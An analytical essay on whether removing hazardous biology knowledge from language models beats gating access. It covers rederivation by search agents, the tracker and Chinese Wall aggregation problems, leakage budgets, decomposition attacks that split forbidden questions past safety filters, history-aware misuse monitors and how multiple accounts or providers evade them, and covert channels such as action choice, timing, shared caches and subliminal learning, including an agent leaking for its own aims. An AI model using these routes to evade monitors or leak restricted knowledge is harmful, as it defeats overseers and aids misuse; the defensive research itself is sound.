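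Uzunoglu and colleagues place scientific discoveries between the two kinds of fact, because discoveries usually begin as plausible guesses. They trained models from two open families to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA with given effects. They counted how often the models exactly reproduced results that came after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The models made more discoveries when more of the facts in their training data appeared exactly once. This benefit could carry over from one science to another if the training also included data from the target field. That is some reason to think that removing a field's data would make rediscovery harder, but the models tested had that data, so the experiments don't show what a filtered model could do.

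The paper also gives a formula for how many wrong guesses accompany each discovery. Let γ be the average probability that one of the model's plausible new proposals is true. Then

expected discoveries ÷ expected wrong guesses = γ ÷ (1 − γ)

If γ is 0.1, the model produces nine plausible but wrong proposals for every right one, and the user has to work out which is right. In biology this usually takes laboratory work, which is slow, expensive and hard to do without skill. In software, an agent can often run the program and check the result. Rederivation is therefore a much more serious problem for removal in cybersecurity than in biology.

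Answers are also easy to check in mathematics, where models have gone well beyond their training data. Uzunoglu and colleagues mention that, while their paper was in progress, leading models contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. Nobody could have filtered that counterexample out of the training data, because it had not been found yet.

### Knowing facts and having practical skill

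Even if an agent recovers every missing fact, its user may still lack the practical skill to carry out a dangerous project. Some laboratory skills are rarely written down, such as recognising a failing cell culture by its appearance or knowing which step of a protocol tends to go wrong. If nobody has written this knowledge down, an agent can't find it by searching and a filter can't remove it from the training data. Removal could still make a difference if an unfiltered model has absorbed thousands of passing remarks about failed experiments. Even if each remark is public, an agent would have trouble finding and combining them all when it needed them.

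In software, an agent can acquire skills missing from its training data by running code, reading the error messages and trying something else. In a laboratory, someone has to perform each attempt and report the result, unless the agent controls the equipment.

### What searching costs an attacker

Supporters of removal can reply that making an agent look things up is useful in itself. A commenter on Roland and colleagues' summary of GRAM argued that the developer of a closed model can monitor the text in the model's context and flag it before the model gives dangerous instructions. The commenter added that rederiving the knowledge takes more computation, because the model may first have to read millions of tokens of virology.

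O'Brien and colleagues also argue that if the information is easy to find, the model adds little, because a person could search for it without the model. This is true of a single fact, but it is less convincing for an agent that can read hundreds of papers, discard the irrelevant ones and explain the rest to someone with no training in biology.

Searching also takes less effort once an agent has a memory. If the literature agent ran on a filtered model, it would know little dangerous virology at the start of its first week, but its notes could contain a lot of it by the second. A WMDP test of the model alone would give the same score in both weeks. Xu and colleagues therefore distinguish claims about a model from claims about a whole system, which must also cover document stores, caches and the agent's memory. They also call for tests after later updates, because removed information can return.

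A provider can restrict which sites its agents search and check what they retrieve, but this blocks some legitimate work. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) tested a filter on the answers of eight models. For agents that searched the web, the filter cut the rate of harmful answers from 46% to 5%, but it wrongly flagged 21% to 25% of harmless answers, compared with 7% to 9% for models without search. A literature agent spends most of its time searching, so errors near the higher rate would be a constant nuisance.

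The reply works mainly for models that run on a provider's own servers. Someone who downloads an open model can connect it to their own search tool or a folder of papers, and no provider sees the text. Removal still slows that person down and may make the results worse, but monitoring can't add any protection. This weakens the case for removal in open models, where it is otherwise strongest.

When a provider hosts the model, removing hazardous knowledge and restricting search is partly a form of gating, but the removal adds a barrier. If a classifier fails on a model that still has the knowledge, the model may answer an attacker straight from its weights. With a filtered model, the attacker usually also has to get the right documents past the provider's checks.

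### An experiment that could settle it

No published test appears to compare a filtered and an unfiltered leading model as agents with open search. Such a test would need two models that differed only in their training data, and a harmless subject to remove. The subject could be an obscure programming language, since software can check whether the agent's programs work. It could also be a safe laboratory procedure that volunteers carry out with the agent's help, which would also measure practical skill.

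Both agents would attempt whole tasks, with and without search. The figures below are invented to show how to read the result.

| Tasks completed | No search | Open search |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model | 80% | 85% |
| Filtered model | 30% | 75% |

A simple measure of the remaining protection is

protection left = gap with search ÷ gap without search

Here the gap shrinks from 50 points to 10, so one fifth of the protection is left. O'Brien and colleagues' test would give a figure close to zero, but only for questions that came with the answer. The researchers should also record how much time and money each agent needed, how many searches it made, and how many of those a monitor would have flagged, because a filtered agent that succeeds only after two days of conspicuous searching is much less useful to an attacker than one that succeeds in ten minutes.

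To measure rederivation, the researchers could repeat the test after blocking every page that states the answer. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes a stricter version, which removes both a result and the knowledge that directly leads to it, then asks the model to derive the result again. This works only if the knowledge is actually removed, and *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that telling a modern model to behave as if it had an earlier cutoff does not reliably remove what it knows. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues) instead restates famous discoveries as puzzles without the usual terms, but a model might still recognise them. Unlearning carries a similar risk, because it often hides knowledge without removing it.

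Filtering before training is the cleanest method, though the researchers would still have to check for leaks. Levine and colleagues filtered out anything written after 1930 from their data, yet their largest model still had knowledge of the United Nations and the division of Germany.

The main obstacle to this comparison is the cost of training a leading model twice. If GRAM works at that size, a developer could make the comparison much more cheaply by training one model and running the agent with the module on and then off.

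## Inference and aggregation from permitted answers

A gate usually checks one answer at a time. Even if it checks each one correctly, someone may be able to combine the permitted answers to learn what the gate was meant to protect.

In inference, someone deduces a protected fact from permitted ones. Suppose the subject of a project at the biosecurity laboratory is secret, but the project's room number is not. If a published safety rule reserves that room for work on one family of viruses, anyone who knows the room and the rule can deduce the subject. In aggregation, a collection is more sensitive than any item in it. One employee's phone number is harmless, but an organisation may want to keep its full staff directory from outsiders.

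Researchers on multilevel databases, whose records carry different labels, worked on both inference and aggregation. Teresa Lunt argued in 1989 that many apparent aggregation problems are easier than they look. Often only the link between two items, such as which employee works on which project, is sensitive, so the designer can leave both items public and restrict the link. Sushil Jajodia and Catherine Meadows later surveyed the ways users can deduce protected data from such databases. The hardest cases are those that depend on what users already know from other sources, because the database has no record of that knowledge.

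Hazardous knowledge raises both the inference and aggregation problems, and an agent makes aggregation easy. Even if the literature agent bases its summary entirely on public papers, the summary could be more sensitive than any of them.

### The tracker

Statistical databases report totals and averages for groups of people but are supposed to hide individual records. In *The Tracker* (1979), Denning, Denning and Schwartz showed that refusing queries that cover too few people almost always fails to protect those records.

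Their example is a college with 12 employees. The database refuses any query that covers fewer than two people or more than ten. (Without the upper limit, a user could ask about everyone except one person and subtract.) Dodd is the only female professor of computer science, so the database won't report the total salary of that group. It does answer these two queries:

- Total salary of all women: $90,000
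- Total salary of all women except computer science professors: $75,000

Dodd therefore earns $15,000. The database applied its rule correctly both times.

This method needs a pair of groups chosen to isolate Dodd. Denning and colleagues also found a general version, in which one ordinary group, such as men, unlocks every forbidden query. If C is the forbidden group, then

total(C) = total(C or men) + total(C or women) − total(everyone)

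because the first two totals together count everyone once and the members of C a second time. For Dodd, this gives $119,000 + $90,000 − $194,000 = $15,000. The database won't report the total for everyone, but the user can get it by adding the totals for men and women.

Almost every database has a group that works this way, and it is usually easy to find. Denning and colleagues concluded that severe limits on group size would make a database useless for statistics and still not secure its records.

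Ordinary access control does not solve the problem. *Secure Databases* (1979) points out that even mechanisms that track where information came from have "no notion of a history of information already given out". Denning and Schlorer's *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* discusses other techniques, including adding random noise. Noise suits statistics better than hazardous knowledge. An average salary is still useful if it is slightly wrong, but a small error in a laboratory protocol may make it useless, or dangerous to an honest researcher who follows it.

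### The Chinese Wall

Some access rules depend on what the user has already accessed. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) formalised one that British financial firms already had to follow. Under this rule, an analyst who has seen one oil company's confidential plans must not advise a rival oil company but may still advise a bank.

The model groups files by company and puts competing companies in the same conflict class. The system keeps a table of which files each user has opened. It grants a request only if the user has already opened files from that company, or has opened nothing from that company's conflict class. A new analyst can therefore start with any company, but opening Oil Company A's files blocks access to those of its competitor, Oil Company B.

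Brewer and Nash argued that Bell and LaPadula's model can't properly represent the Chinese Wall policy, because the model's permissions don't depend on what a user has already read. In *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, Sandhu (1992) nevertheless proposed enforcing the policy with a lattice. Sandhu notes in *The Chinese Wall Lattice* that the labels then have to change over time.

The policy also needs a rule for writing to files. Suppose Ana can read the files of Oil Company A and a bank, while Ben can read those of Oil Company B and the same bank. If Ana copies Oil Company A's plans into the bank's files, Ben can read them there. Brewer and Nash let a user write to a company's files only if that user can't read any other company's confidential files. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, objected that under this rule each user can write to only one file, and only early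 on. Kessler's alternative adds new walls as information moves.

A provider could treat the components of a dangerous project like competing companies under a conflict-of-interest rule, so that a user who reads one component loses access to the others. This would stop a single user from collecting the full set on that system, but it would also block any virologist whose ordinary work needs two of the components. The provider would then have to clear some people for the whole set, which amounts to an access tier.

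Brewer and Nash acknowledge that their model accounts only for what a user has read on the system itself. They also say they assume that a firm can disguise a company's data well enough to share it, and they set aside the problem of inference. The Chinese Wall therefore addresses only aggregation, and only for collections that someone has listed beforehand.

### Measuring leakage in bits

Information theory measures what an answer reveals by how much it reduces an observer's uncertainty. If a secret is equally likely to be any of N options, the uncertainty is log₂ N bits. This is the number of yes-or-no answers needed to identify the secret when each answer halves the options.

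Suppose the secret is one of 64 equally likely options, so the observer starts with log₂ 64 = 6 bits of uncertainty. Three answers that each halve the options leave 32, then 16, then 8. The remaining uncertainty is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so

leakage = uncertainty before − uncertainty after = 6 − 3 = 3 bits

The observer's chance of guessing correctly has risen from 1 in 64 to 1 in 8. Three more answers of the same kind would reveal the secret, even though each of the six leaks only one bit. (If some options are more likely than others, the uncertainty is the average of log₂(1/p), where p is each option's probability.)

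Adding up the leakage of each answer and stopping at a limit is safe if the answers overlap, because the true total is then lower than the sum. It can fail if some answers leak more together than they do separately. Suppose the secret is either heads or tails, and someone tosses a fair coin. An agent learns the result of the toss from one answer and whether it matches the secret from another. Either answer alone leaks nothing, but together they reveal the secret.

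Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, prove a bound that allows for this. They consider a safeguard that limits each answer's leakage to ε but can't see earlier conversations. After k answers,

total leakage ≤ kε + dependence

The dependence term measures how much the answers reveal about each other to someone who already knows the secret. In the coin example it is one bit, because anyone who knows the secret can work out either answer from the other. In the example with 64 options it is zero, because the secret alone determines each answer. The bounds then add up to kε.

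This leads to a leakage budget. If the dependence is zero and the provider will tolerate B bits in total, it can give B ÷ ε answers. To leave an observer with at least 16 of the 64 options, or 4 bits of uncertainty, the provider can afford to leak 2 bits, which is two yes-or-no answers. (Channel capacity does a similar job for covert channels, by measuring the most information that a path can carry.)

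Glukhov and colleagues count only growing confidence in forbidden answers, since a user who becomes sure of something harmless is no threat. For a question with one correct answer, their measure is

leakage = p(after) × log(p(after) ÷ p(before))

where p is the attacker's confidence in that answer. With base-2 logarithms, narrowing 64 options to 8 scores 1/8 × 3 = 0.375 bits, while identifying the answer scores the full 6. This seems a better measure of danger, because shortening a long list helps an attacker little until the list is very short.

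### What a budget costs honest users

Glukhov and colleagues also describe a safeguard that enforces the limit. It gives the model's real answer with probability t and otherwise returns an empty reply, where

t = ε ÷ (the most that one unprotected answer could leak)

Suppose one answer could leak 1 bit, the dependence is zero, and the provider wants 100 answers to leak at most 2 bits in total. Then ε and t are both 0.02. An honest user who asks about the protected subject would get a real reply 2% of the time.

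A better safeguard could improve on this, but only up to a limit. Glukhov and colleagues prove an upper bound on how much an honest user can learn under any safeguard that keeps leakage below a threshold ε. Roughly, the bound gets lower as the user's question gets closer to the forbidden one, so a vaccine researcher would lose much more useful information than a historian.

In practice, nobody can calculate such a budget for virology. The provider would have to list every forbidden question and work out the worst case across everything an attacker might already know. A dangerous method also isn't one of 64 known options. The theory is more useful for explaining why limiting each answer to a safe amount doesn't make a hundred answers safe in combination.

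### Splitting a forbidden question

In a decomposition attack, a user splits a forbidden request into parts that a model will answer and then combines the replies. Glukhov and colleagues tested this on biology and chemistry questions from WMDP that a safety filter had flagged as unsafe. A small attacking model asked a larger model related questions, and the same filter checked the questions and replies. The researchers compared this attack with PAIR, an automated jailbreak that keeps rewording a prompt until it works.

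With Mistral-7B as the attacker, splitting the questions scored 0.95 on the leakage measure for biology, compared with 0.43 for PAIR. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the scores were 0.59 and 0.28. The Llama attacker set off the filter only 0.03 times per biology attack on average, although each attack usually involved six exchanges. The advantage over PAIR was smaller in chemistry, where it was not statistically significant for Mistral.

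These were multiple-choice questions, so the attacker only had to become more confident in one of four answers. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) used 50 harder biology questions, chosen because strong models could answer them, safety-trained models refused them and weak models usually got them wrong. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of them correctly when asked directly and at most 18.7% under ordinary jailbreaks. When a weak model split the questions into parts and combined GPT-5's replies, it got 50.6% right. Splitting had no such advantage against models that were easier to jailbreak, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it may become relatively more attractive to attackers as other safeguards improve.

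Agents have the same weakness when they carry out tasks. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, built 253 harmful tasks that divide naturally into steps. Leading agents often refused the whole tasks but refused the separate steps much less often. Three safety classifiers rated about 97% of the steps harmless, and most of the steps were harmless on their own. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Brittle is Agent Safety*, found that agents mostly decide whether a task is safe before they start and rarely reconsider as they work. Such an agent is unlikely to notice that its steps together form a harmful task.

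### Monitors that judge whole histories

A monitor that remembers earlier requests has a better chance of noticing. Researchers have built several since 2025.

Brown and colleagues' 2025 defence keeps each user's 30 most suspicious prompts and judges them together. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) is closer to a Chinese Wall. Experts list the components of each kind of attack, and the system records which components a user has obtained in any session. It flags the user once the record contains a large enough share of one list. Repeated or harmless sessions add nothing to the record, so an attacker can't avoid being flagged by flooding it.

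Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, describe a system for detecting attackers who use many accounts. It groups similar conversations from all users and sends suspicious groups to a language model for review. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 simulated agent conversations, some of which contained split tasks.

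The table compares monitors with and without access to history. AUC is the chance that a monitor rates a random harmful case as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Study | What the monitor remembers | Without history | With history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues, 2025 | One user's most suspicious prompts | AUC 0.71 | AUC 0.86 |
| Isak and Dressman | Components one user has obtained | 44.6% caught | 75.0% caught |
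| Pramod and colleagues | One whole conversation | 78.4% caught | 94.3% caught |
| Brown and colleagues, 2026, 10 times as much harmless traffic | Similar conversations across accounts | 75.0% caught | 81.1% to 87.2% caught |
| The same, 100 times as much | The same | 55% caught | 65.8% caught |

History helped in every study, but the figures are not comparable, and most come from easier conditions than a provider would face. In the figures from Pramod and colleagues, the monitor could flag up to 10% of harmless conversations, which is more than any large provider could review. In the last row, the monitor wrongly refused something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. At that rate, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would interrupt about 14,700 of them and still miss a third of the attacks. Real attacks are probably much rarer than one conversation in a hundred, and the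 advantage of history shrank as the share of harmless traffic grew.

Monitors also have trouble with timing. Pramod and colleagues credited a monitor only if its first flag came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task. Even the best monitor did this in only about half of the split tasks, mostly because monitors flagged too early. For hazardous knowledge, an early flag is safer than a late one, but it means the monitor is reacting to preparation that honest users also do. When the agent refused the first harmful request, monitors that judged its actions still flagged 28% to 48% of conversations on most models.

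### Refusals, budgets and linked accounts

To counter splitting, Wybitul proposes refusing grey-zone questions by default, so that an attacker needs credentials as well as clever prompts. This should stop many casual attackers. However, the provider must still answer some questions without credentials, and people can combine those answers too. Extending the refusals to basic biology would require students to get credentials. Default refusal also doesn't stop a cleared user from openly asking for every component.

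A per-user budget would limit how much one person learns, but two people can pool their answers. In the earlier example of a secret with 64 options, suppose each user may learn 3 bits. Ana asks three questions that narrow the options to 8, and Ben asks three different questions that also leave him with 8. If each of the six answers halves the options left by the others, Ana and Ben can identify the secret by pooling their answers, while both stay within their budgets.

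It is also unclear when a budget should refill. People don't unlearn what they have read, so a strict budget would never refill, and a busy virologist might use it up in a week. If it refills every month, a patient attacker can get around it by waiting.

Linking accounts helps when one person controls several. Isak and Dressman suggest using payment details, devices or internet addresses, since their own system follows only a single user ID. Brown and colleagues' 2026 monitor links conversations by content, which works even if the accounts share none of these. Six testers who could see how the monitor worked attacked it for two months and found that renaming files or using different vocabulary could scatter one attack across several groups and delay its detection. The researchers changed the system in response, but they say it does not solve the problem.

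Gating has an advantage here, because identity checks let a provider attach one history to one verified person. But the provider must then keep and compare years of sensitive questions, which is the kind of surveillance that critics of verification fear. Identity checks also don't settle whether to track individuals or groups. The laboratory's virologists share their findings as part of their work, so separate budgets for each of them would not limit what the group learns. If the whole laboratory shared one budget, a few busy colleagues could use it up.

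### Raising an agent's label as it reads

Ordinary information-flow control doesn't help with aggregation, because the join of two public labels is still public. The provider could add a rule for listed combinations:

label(context) = join of the documents' labels ⊕ label of every listed combination that the context completes

Suppose two public papers are harmless alone, but the provider has listed the pair as (restricted, {virology}). The literature agent reads one on Monday and can still post to the website. When it opens the other on Tuesday, its context takes the restricted label, and the software stops it from posting there.

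A Chinese Wall, which restricts what someone may read based on what they have already read, suits agents better than people in one respect. An analyst who has read one company's plans can't forget them before advising a rival, but a provider can clear an agent's context before its next task. The software also logs every document the agent opens, which provides the record required to enforce the rule.

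The rule still fails if the parts are combined elsewhere. A staff member can read one paper in each of two sessions and combine them afterwards. The agent's notes can also bring together material from different sessions. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) warns that material can build up in any store that persists between sessions without recording where its contents came from. The provider would also have to label notes, track what each reader has received and combine those histories, which would make label creep worse.

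Someone also has to list the combinations. A store of 1,000 documents contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three, so no expert could check them all. Isak and Dressman's system has the same limit, because it detects only attacks whose components experts have listed. A model could suggest combinations to check, but it would need to understand the hazardous subject well enough to recognise them.

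### Several providers and open models

These replies all depend on a record of what someone has learned, but a provider can record only what happens on its own systems. Ana could ask one company three questions about the secret with 64 options and ask another company the other three. Each company would see a user who had stayed within the budget. Kothamasu and colleagues raise the same objection to monitoring each user, since attackers can send different steps to different models. Isak and Dressman think an attacker could do even better by sending each step to the model least likely to refuse it, though they did not test this.

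Providers could share their records. That would put even more sensitive information in one place, and competitors would have to agree on what counts as suspicious. Shared records would also leave out open models, which anyone can run without keeping a log. In Brown and colleagues' 2025 experiments, the weak model that split the questions and assembled the answers was an open model, so no provider could have observed that part of the attack.

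A query history is most useful when one provider's model is clearly better than the alternatives at some necessary step, because the attacker has to return to that provider. As open models catch up, fewer steps need the best model, so the history captures less of the attacker's activity.

### How far removal avoids the problem

Removing knowledge from a model doesn't require tracking what users have asked before. If a fact is missing from the weights, no sequence of questions can extract it from them, however many accounts an attacker uses.

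In the example with 64 options, suppose filtering leaves a model with only 2 bits of information about the secret, enough to narrow it to 16 options. An attacker can ask the model a thousand questions and still have 16 options left. With an unfiltered model behind a gate, the attacker needs only six useful answers to identify the secret. But if another model or a published paper supplies the 4 bits missing from the filtered model, the attacker can combine the two sources and identify the secret despite the filtering.

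Counting bits also doesn't account for a model's ability to reason. If a model can deduce a missing fact from what it still knows, the filter has removed no information about that fact.

A filter has the same difficulty with aggregation as a gate that checks single answers, because it usually checks one document at a time. It removes a paper that describes a dangerous method but keeps a hundred ordinary papers that each contain a small part of it. Removing those as well would protect against aggregation much better, but it would also remove much of the biology that the laboratory needs. Removal therefore offers little protection when the danger comes from selecting and ordering common knowledge, which an agent does well.

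## Covert channels and how much they can carry

An agent can give away restricted information without stating any of it. Which page it opens next, or how long it takes to reply, may reveal something about what it has read. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) described this kind of leak in ordinary programs, and computer scientists have studied it since.

### Lampson's confinement problem

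In Lampson's example, a customer gives confidential data to a service that someone else wrote. The service might do the work badly, or it might leak the data to the service's owner. The customer can see when the results are wrong, but a leak usually leaves no evidence. The confinement problem is how to make sure that the service can't pass the data to anyone except the customer.

Some of the leaks that Lampson lists are obvious, such as sending the owner a message or saving the data until the owner next uses the service. Others are much less so:

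- The service encodes data in its bill, which the owner has to see.
- It opens and closes a file in a pattern, and another program reads the pattern by checking whether the file is available.
- It varies how hard it works the computer, and another program notices the machine speeding up and slowing down.

Total isolation would stop all of these, but Lampson considered it impractical because a program can do little without calling the operating system. The alternative was to let the customer decide everything about the service that outsiders can observe. For example, the customer would work out the bill in advance, and the system would slow the service if necessary to keep its load at the level the customer specified. The service would also have to keep no information between calls. If these measures were too burdensome, the customer could accept some leakage and limit the amount.

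In the running example, the biosecurity laboratory is the customer and the literature agent is the service. A dishonest staff member does not need a covert channel, because they can read a restricted answer and repeat it to anyone. Covert channels matter more when the agent is the source of the leak, either because hidden instructions have taken it over or it is pursuing its own aim. An honest agent can also leak by accident if an outsider knows how to interpret its behaviour.

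### The US limits on bandwidth

The Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, the US Department of Defense's 1980s standard for secure computers, defines two types of covert channel in its chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels*. In a storage channel, one program changes something that another can read, directly or indirectly, as in Lampson's trick with the file. In a timing channel, one program changes how it uses the system, and another detects the effect on response times.

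The guideline judges a channel by its bandwidth, which is the number of bits it can carry per second:

- Above 100 bits per second, the bandwidth is high, and a system holding classified information should not have such a channel. Many computer terminals of the time ran at about this speed, and it seemed wrong to call a computer secure if secrets could leave it as fast as ordinary output.
- Below 1 bit per second, a channel is acceptable in most settings.
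- Above 1 bit every ten seconds, the system should be able to log use of the channel wherever possible.

The guideline permits slow channels because narrowing a channel often slows the computer for everyone, and some channels are too deeply embedded in a system's design to remove practically. Logging is less burdensome and gives administrators a chance to catch a serious leak. Steven Lipner reached a similar conclusion in 1975, according to lecture slides from Purdue University. He thought that designers could close storage channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing timing channels would slow the system unreasonably. Each program would need a clock that depended only on its own activity, and even that might fail, because users have their own clocks.

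The current US federal catalogue of security controls, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *SC-31(2) Maximum Bandwidth*, similarly states that complete elimination of covert channels is "usually not possible without significant performance impacts". According to csf.tools' *SC-31*, the catalogue's standard sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems all leave out covert channel analysis. A provider could therefore adopt the strictest set without looking for covert channels.

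### Where an agent system can leak

The literature agent has at least six possible channels:

- Choice of action: the agent may search any of several journals, and each journal's website records what it requests.
- Wording: language models may be able to hide messages in ordinary text.
- Timing: people outside the laboratory can see when the agent posts and how long it pauses between requests.
- Shared memory and files: another agent may read its notes, or notice that a file has changed. The shell built by Kim and colleagues covers part of this channel, because a file keeps its label even if a program reaches it by a different path.
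- Shared caches: if the provider reuses work between customers, one customer's activity can speed up another's replies.
- Refusals: a refusal can reveal something about the material behind the gate.

A gate can leak information through its refusals even when it works as intended. Suppose that only one of 64 possible methods is dangerous, and the classifier refuses questions about that method alone. A user who asks about each method in turn can identify the dangerous one without receiving any restricted text. If the classifier refuses questions about all 64, the refusals reveal only that the topic is sensitive, but honest users can't get answers about the 63 harmless methods.

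### Counting the bits

If an agent can freely choose among k actions, and an observer sees which one it takes, the choice carries at most log₂ k bits. With 8 permitted actions,

capacity per action = log₂ 8 = 3 bits

capacity of 1,000 actions = 1,000 × 3 = 3,000 bits

This maximum assumes that the agent and the observer have agreed on a code, that the observer never misreads an action, and that all 8 actions are equally plausible. Usually the task makes some actions much more likely than others. Suppose a normal agent takes one action 93% of the time and each of the other seven 1% of the time. An agent that must match those proportions can convey only about 0.56 bits per action, or 560 bits in 1,000 actions.

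The damage 3,000 bits can do depends on the size of the secret. The table compares an encryption key, a 5,000-word technical protocol, and a model's weights. The assumed protocol has 30,000 characters and compresses to 2 bits per character, and the assumed model has 35 billion 8-bit weights.

| Secret | Size in bits | Time at 100 bits per second | Time at 1 bit per second | Actions at 3 bits each |
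|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 256 | 2.6 seconds | 4 minutes | 86 |
| Technical protocol | 60,000 | 10 minutes | 17 hours | 20,000 |
| Model weights | 280 billion | 89 years | 8,900 years | 93 billion |

A thousand actions could carry eleven keys but only a twentieth of the protocol, so bandwidth limits protect large bodies of knowledge much better than small secrets. A channel of just under 1 bit per second, which the US guideline usually accepts, would leak the key in just over four minutes. For agents, limiting the total number of bits over a week or a project would probably be more useful than limiting bits per second, because an agent may run for days and take few observable actions per minute.

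Some hazardous knowledge is small, though. Someone who already has most of a protocol may lack only one setting, and picking it out of 64 possibilities takes 6 bits, or two of the agent's actions. An agent can also reveal that a public paper matters by pointing to it, which takes far fewer bits than transmitting the paper. Unlike a key, which the laboratory can replace if it suspects a leak, the setting that makes a method work can't be changed.

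### What a website can learn from an agent's choices

Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured how much agents reveal when they browse in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*. Their agents were not trying to leak anything. The observer ran a website the agents visited and tried to infer what the user had asked from the pages the agents requested.

The researchers first compared six kinds of signal in a test with four possible secrets, where guessing would be right 25% of the time.

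| What the website observes | Maximum capacity | Secrets identified correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Which of k pages the agent opens | log₂ k | 93.8 |
| Whether the agent makes a request | 1 bit | 89.6 |
| How many requests it makes, up to k | log₂ k | 73.5 |
| The order in which it opens m pages | log₂ (m!) | 67.9 |
| How much data it fetches, in b ranges | log₂ b | 62.4 |
| How long it waits, in b ranges | log₂ b | 58.6 |

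These percentages leave out trials in which the website detected no signal. A choice among four pages could carry 2 bits in theory. At 93.8% accuracy, it carries about 1.6 bits if mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options. The order in which pages are fetched has the highest theoretical capacity for a given number of pages, but agents often fetch pages in parallel or rearrange them, so the website frequently misreads the signal.

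The researchers combined many choices to reconstruct the main concepts in users' questions, with an average F1 score of 0.89. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls if the reconstruction misses concepts or adds wrong ones. Four existing defences, including FIDES, lowered the score by at most 0.03.

Costa and colleagues assume that the user's messages are public, so FIDES was not designed to hide them, and the result counts less against FIDES than it seems to. A stricter label policy could stop the website from getting more information by blocking web requests once an agent had read anything restricted. The experiment is stronger evidence that an agent's ordinary choices can reveal a lot, and that a provider can't rely on scanning outgoing messages for sensitive text.

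Liang and colleagues' own defence has the agent's software fetch every page linked from the site, whatever the user asked, and lets the agent choose among the stored copies. If the agent needs more pages later, the software mixes those requests with random ones. F1 fell from 0.89 to 0.39. The website still received requests for nearly all the relevant topics but could no longer distinguish them from the decoys. The defence needed 4.3 to 4.5 times as many page fetches and increased the model's running time by about 30%.

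### Leaks through shared caches

Many providers save a model's calculations for the start of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt starts the same way. This prompt caching saves money and speeds up replies. If customers share a cache, an unusually fast reply suggests that someone else recently sent the same text.

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 providers for prompt caching in September and October 2024. They compared response times for prompts that could have been cached with those for random prompts that could not. They detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all their customers. After the researchers told the providers, at least five made changes, such as ending the sharing or correcting their documentation.

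Gu and colleagues could not recover whole prompts in practice. An attacker would have to guess each token correctly in order, and every guess puts the attacker's own text in the cache, which spoils repeat measurements. For hazardous knowledge, a shared cache therefore mainly lets an attacker confirm a guess. Someone who already has a copy of a restricted report could find out whether the laboratory is reading it, but someone without a copy could not easily obtain it this way.

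Giving each user a separate cache ends this leak. Gu and colleagues expected this to keep much of the benefit of caching, because different users rarely send long prompts with the same beginning. *Mirage* (2026) treats the lost sharing as a real drawback, a view that is more plausible when many customers use the same long instructions. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) argues that a provider can tie cached text to the user who sent it and still allow some reuse between users.

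Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, are much more pessimistic about sharing a cache while hiding its effects. When a model skips work for one request, every request waiting behind it finishes sooner, so delaying the reply to the first request doesn't hide the saving. In their tests on one server running at up to half its capacity, a single attempt was almost always enough to tell whether a text of at least 256 tokens was in the cache. Adding the random delays tested in *Governing the KV Cache* made little difference.

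They also prove a general limit: the benefit a customer can get from text that k other accounts sent is at most roughly proportional to k × ε, where ε is the leakage the provider allows. At zero leakage, customers get no benefit and only the provider keeps the savings, because any speed-up a customer can notice also reveals something about what the other accounts sent. Sharing is still reasonable for text that isn't secret, such as standard instructions that every customer receives.

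Sun and Xiao recommend a separate cache for each group of people who trust one another. Commercial providers now generally separate caches by account, workspace or organisation, but access tiers may need finer divisions, such as one between a laboratory's virologists and its finance staff.

### Training on a cleared agent's outputs

A provider may use an agent's outputs to train another model. In subliminal learning, the second model (the student) picks up a trait of the first (the teacher) from text unrelated to that trait. In the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues, a teacher told to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too.

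Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested whether skills can pass between models in this way. They trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small, randomly generated neural network, a task the student could not have seen. They then trained the student on the teacher's lists of words and answers to ordinary instructions, after filtering out digits and words related to the task. They scored predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always giving the average. The teacher scored 0.92 and the student 0.38, compared with 0.27 for a simple linear formula.

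The student learned the skill only when it was trained to match the teacher's next-token probabilities. When trained on the teacher's text alone, it scored 0.00. Text alone did strengthen a skill the student already had. Training on 11,000 unrelated answers from a teacher good at counting letters raised the student's accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%.

Other experiments have found that the effect is fragile:

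- The two models usually have to share the same base model. A student from a different model family gained nothing from the letter-counting teacher. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, argue that this is because the student learns a shift in the teacher's internal activations, and other models represent the same concepts differently.
- Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of a student's weights instead of a small adapter. Dubiński and colleagues' students also used adapters.
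- In Nief and colleagues' tests, the effect usually faded if the system prompt in use differed from the one in training. They call subliminal learning an "unstable channel".

None of these experiments transferred a body of facts, so they are weak evidence that a student could learn virology from harmless-looking text. The risk is greater when a provider trains its public model on the outputs of a cleared version, because the two models share a base and the provider has the token probabilities. An outsider usually sees only the agent's text and may be training a different base model.

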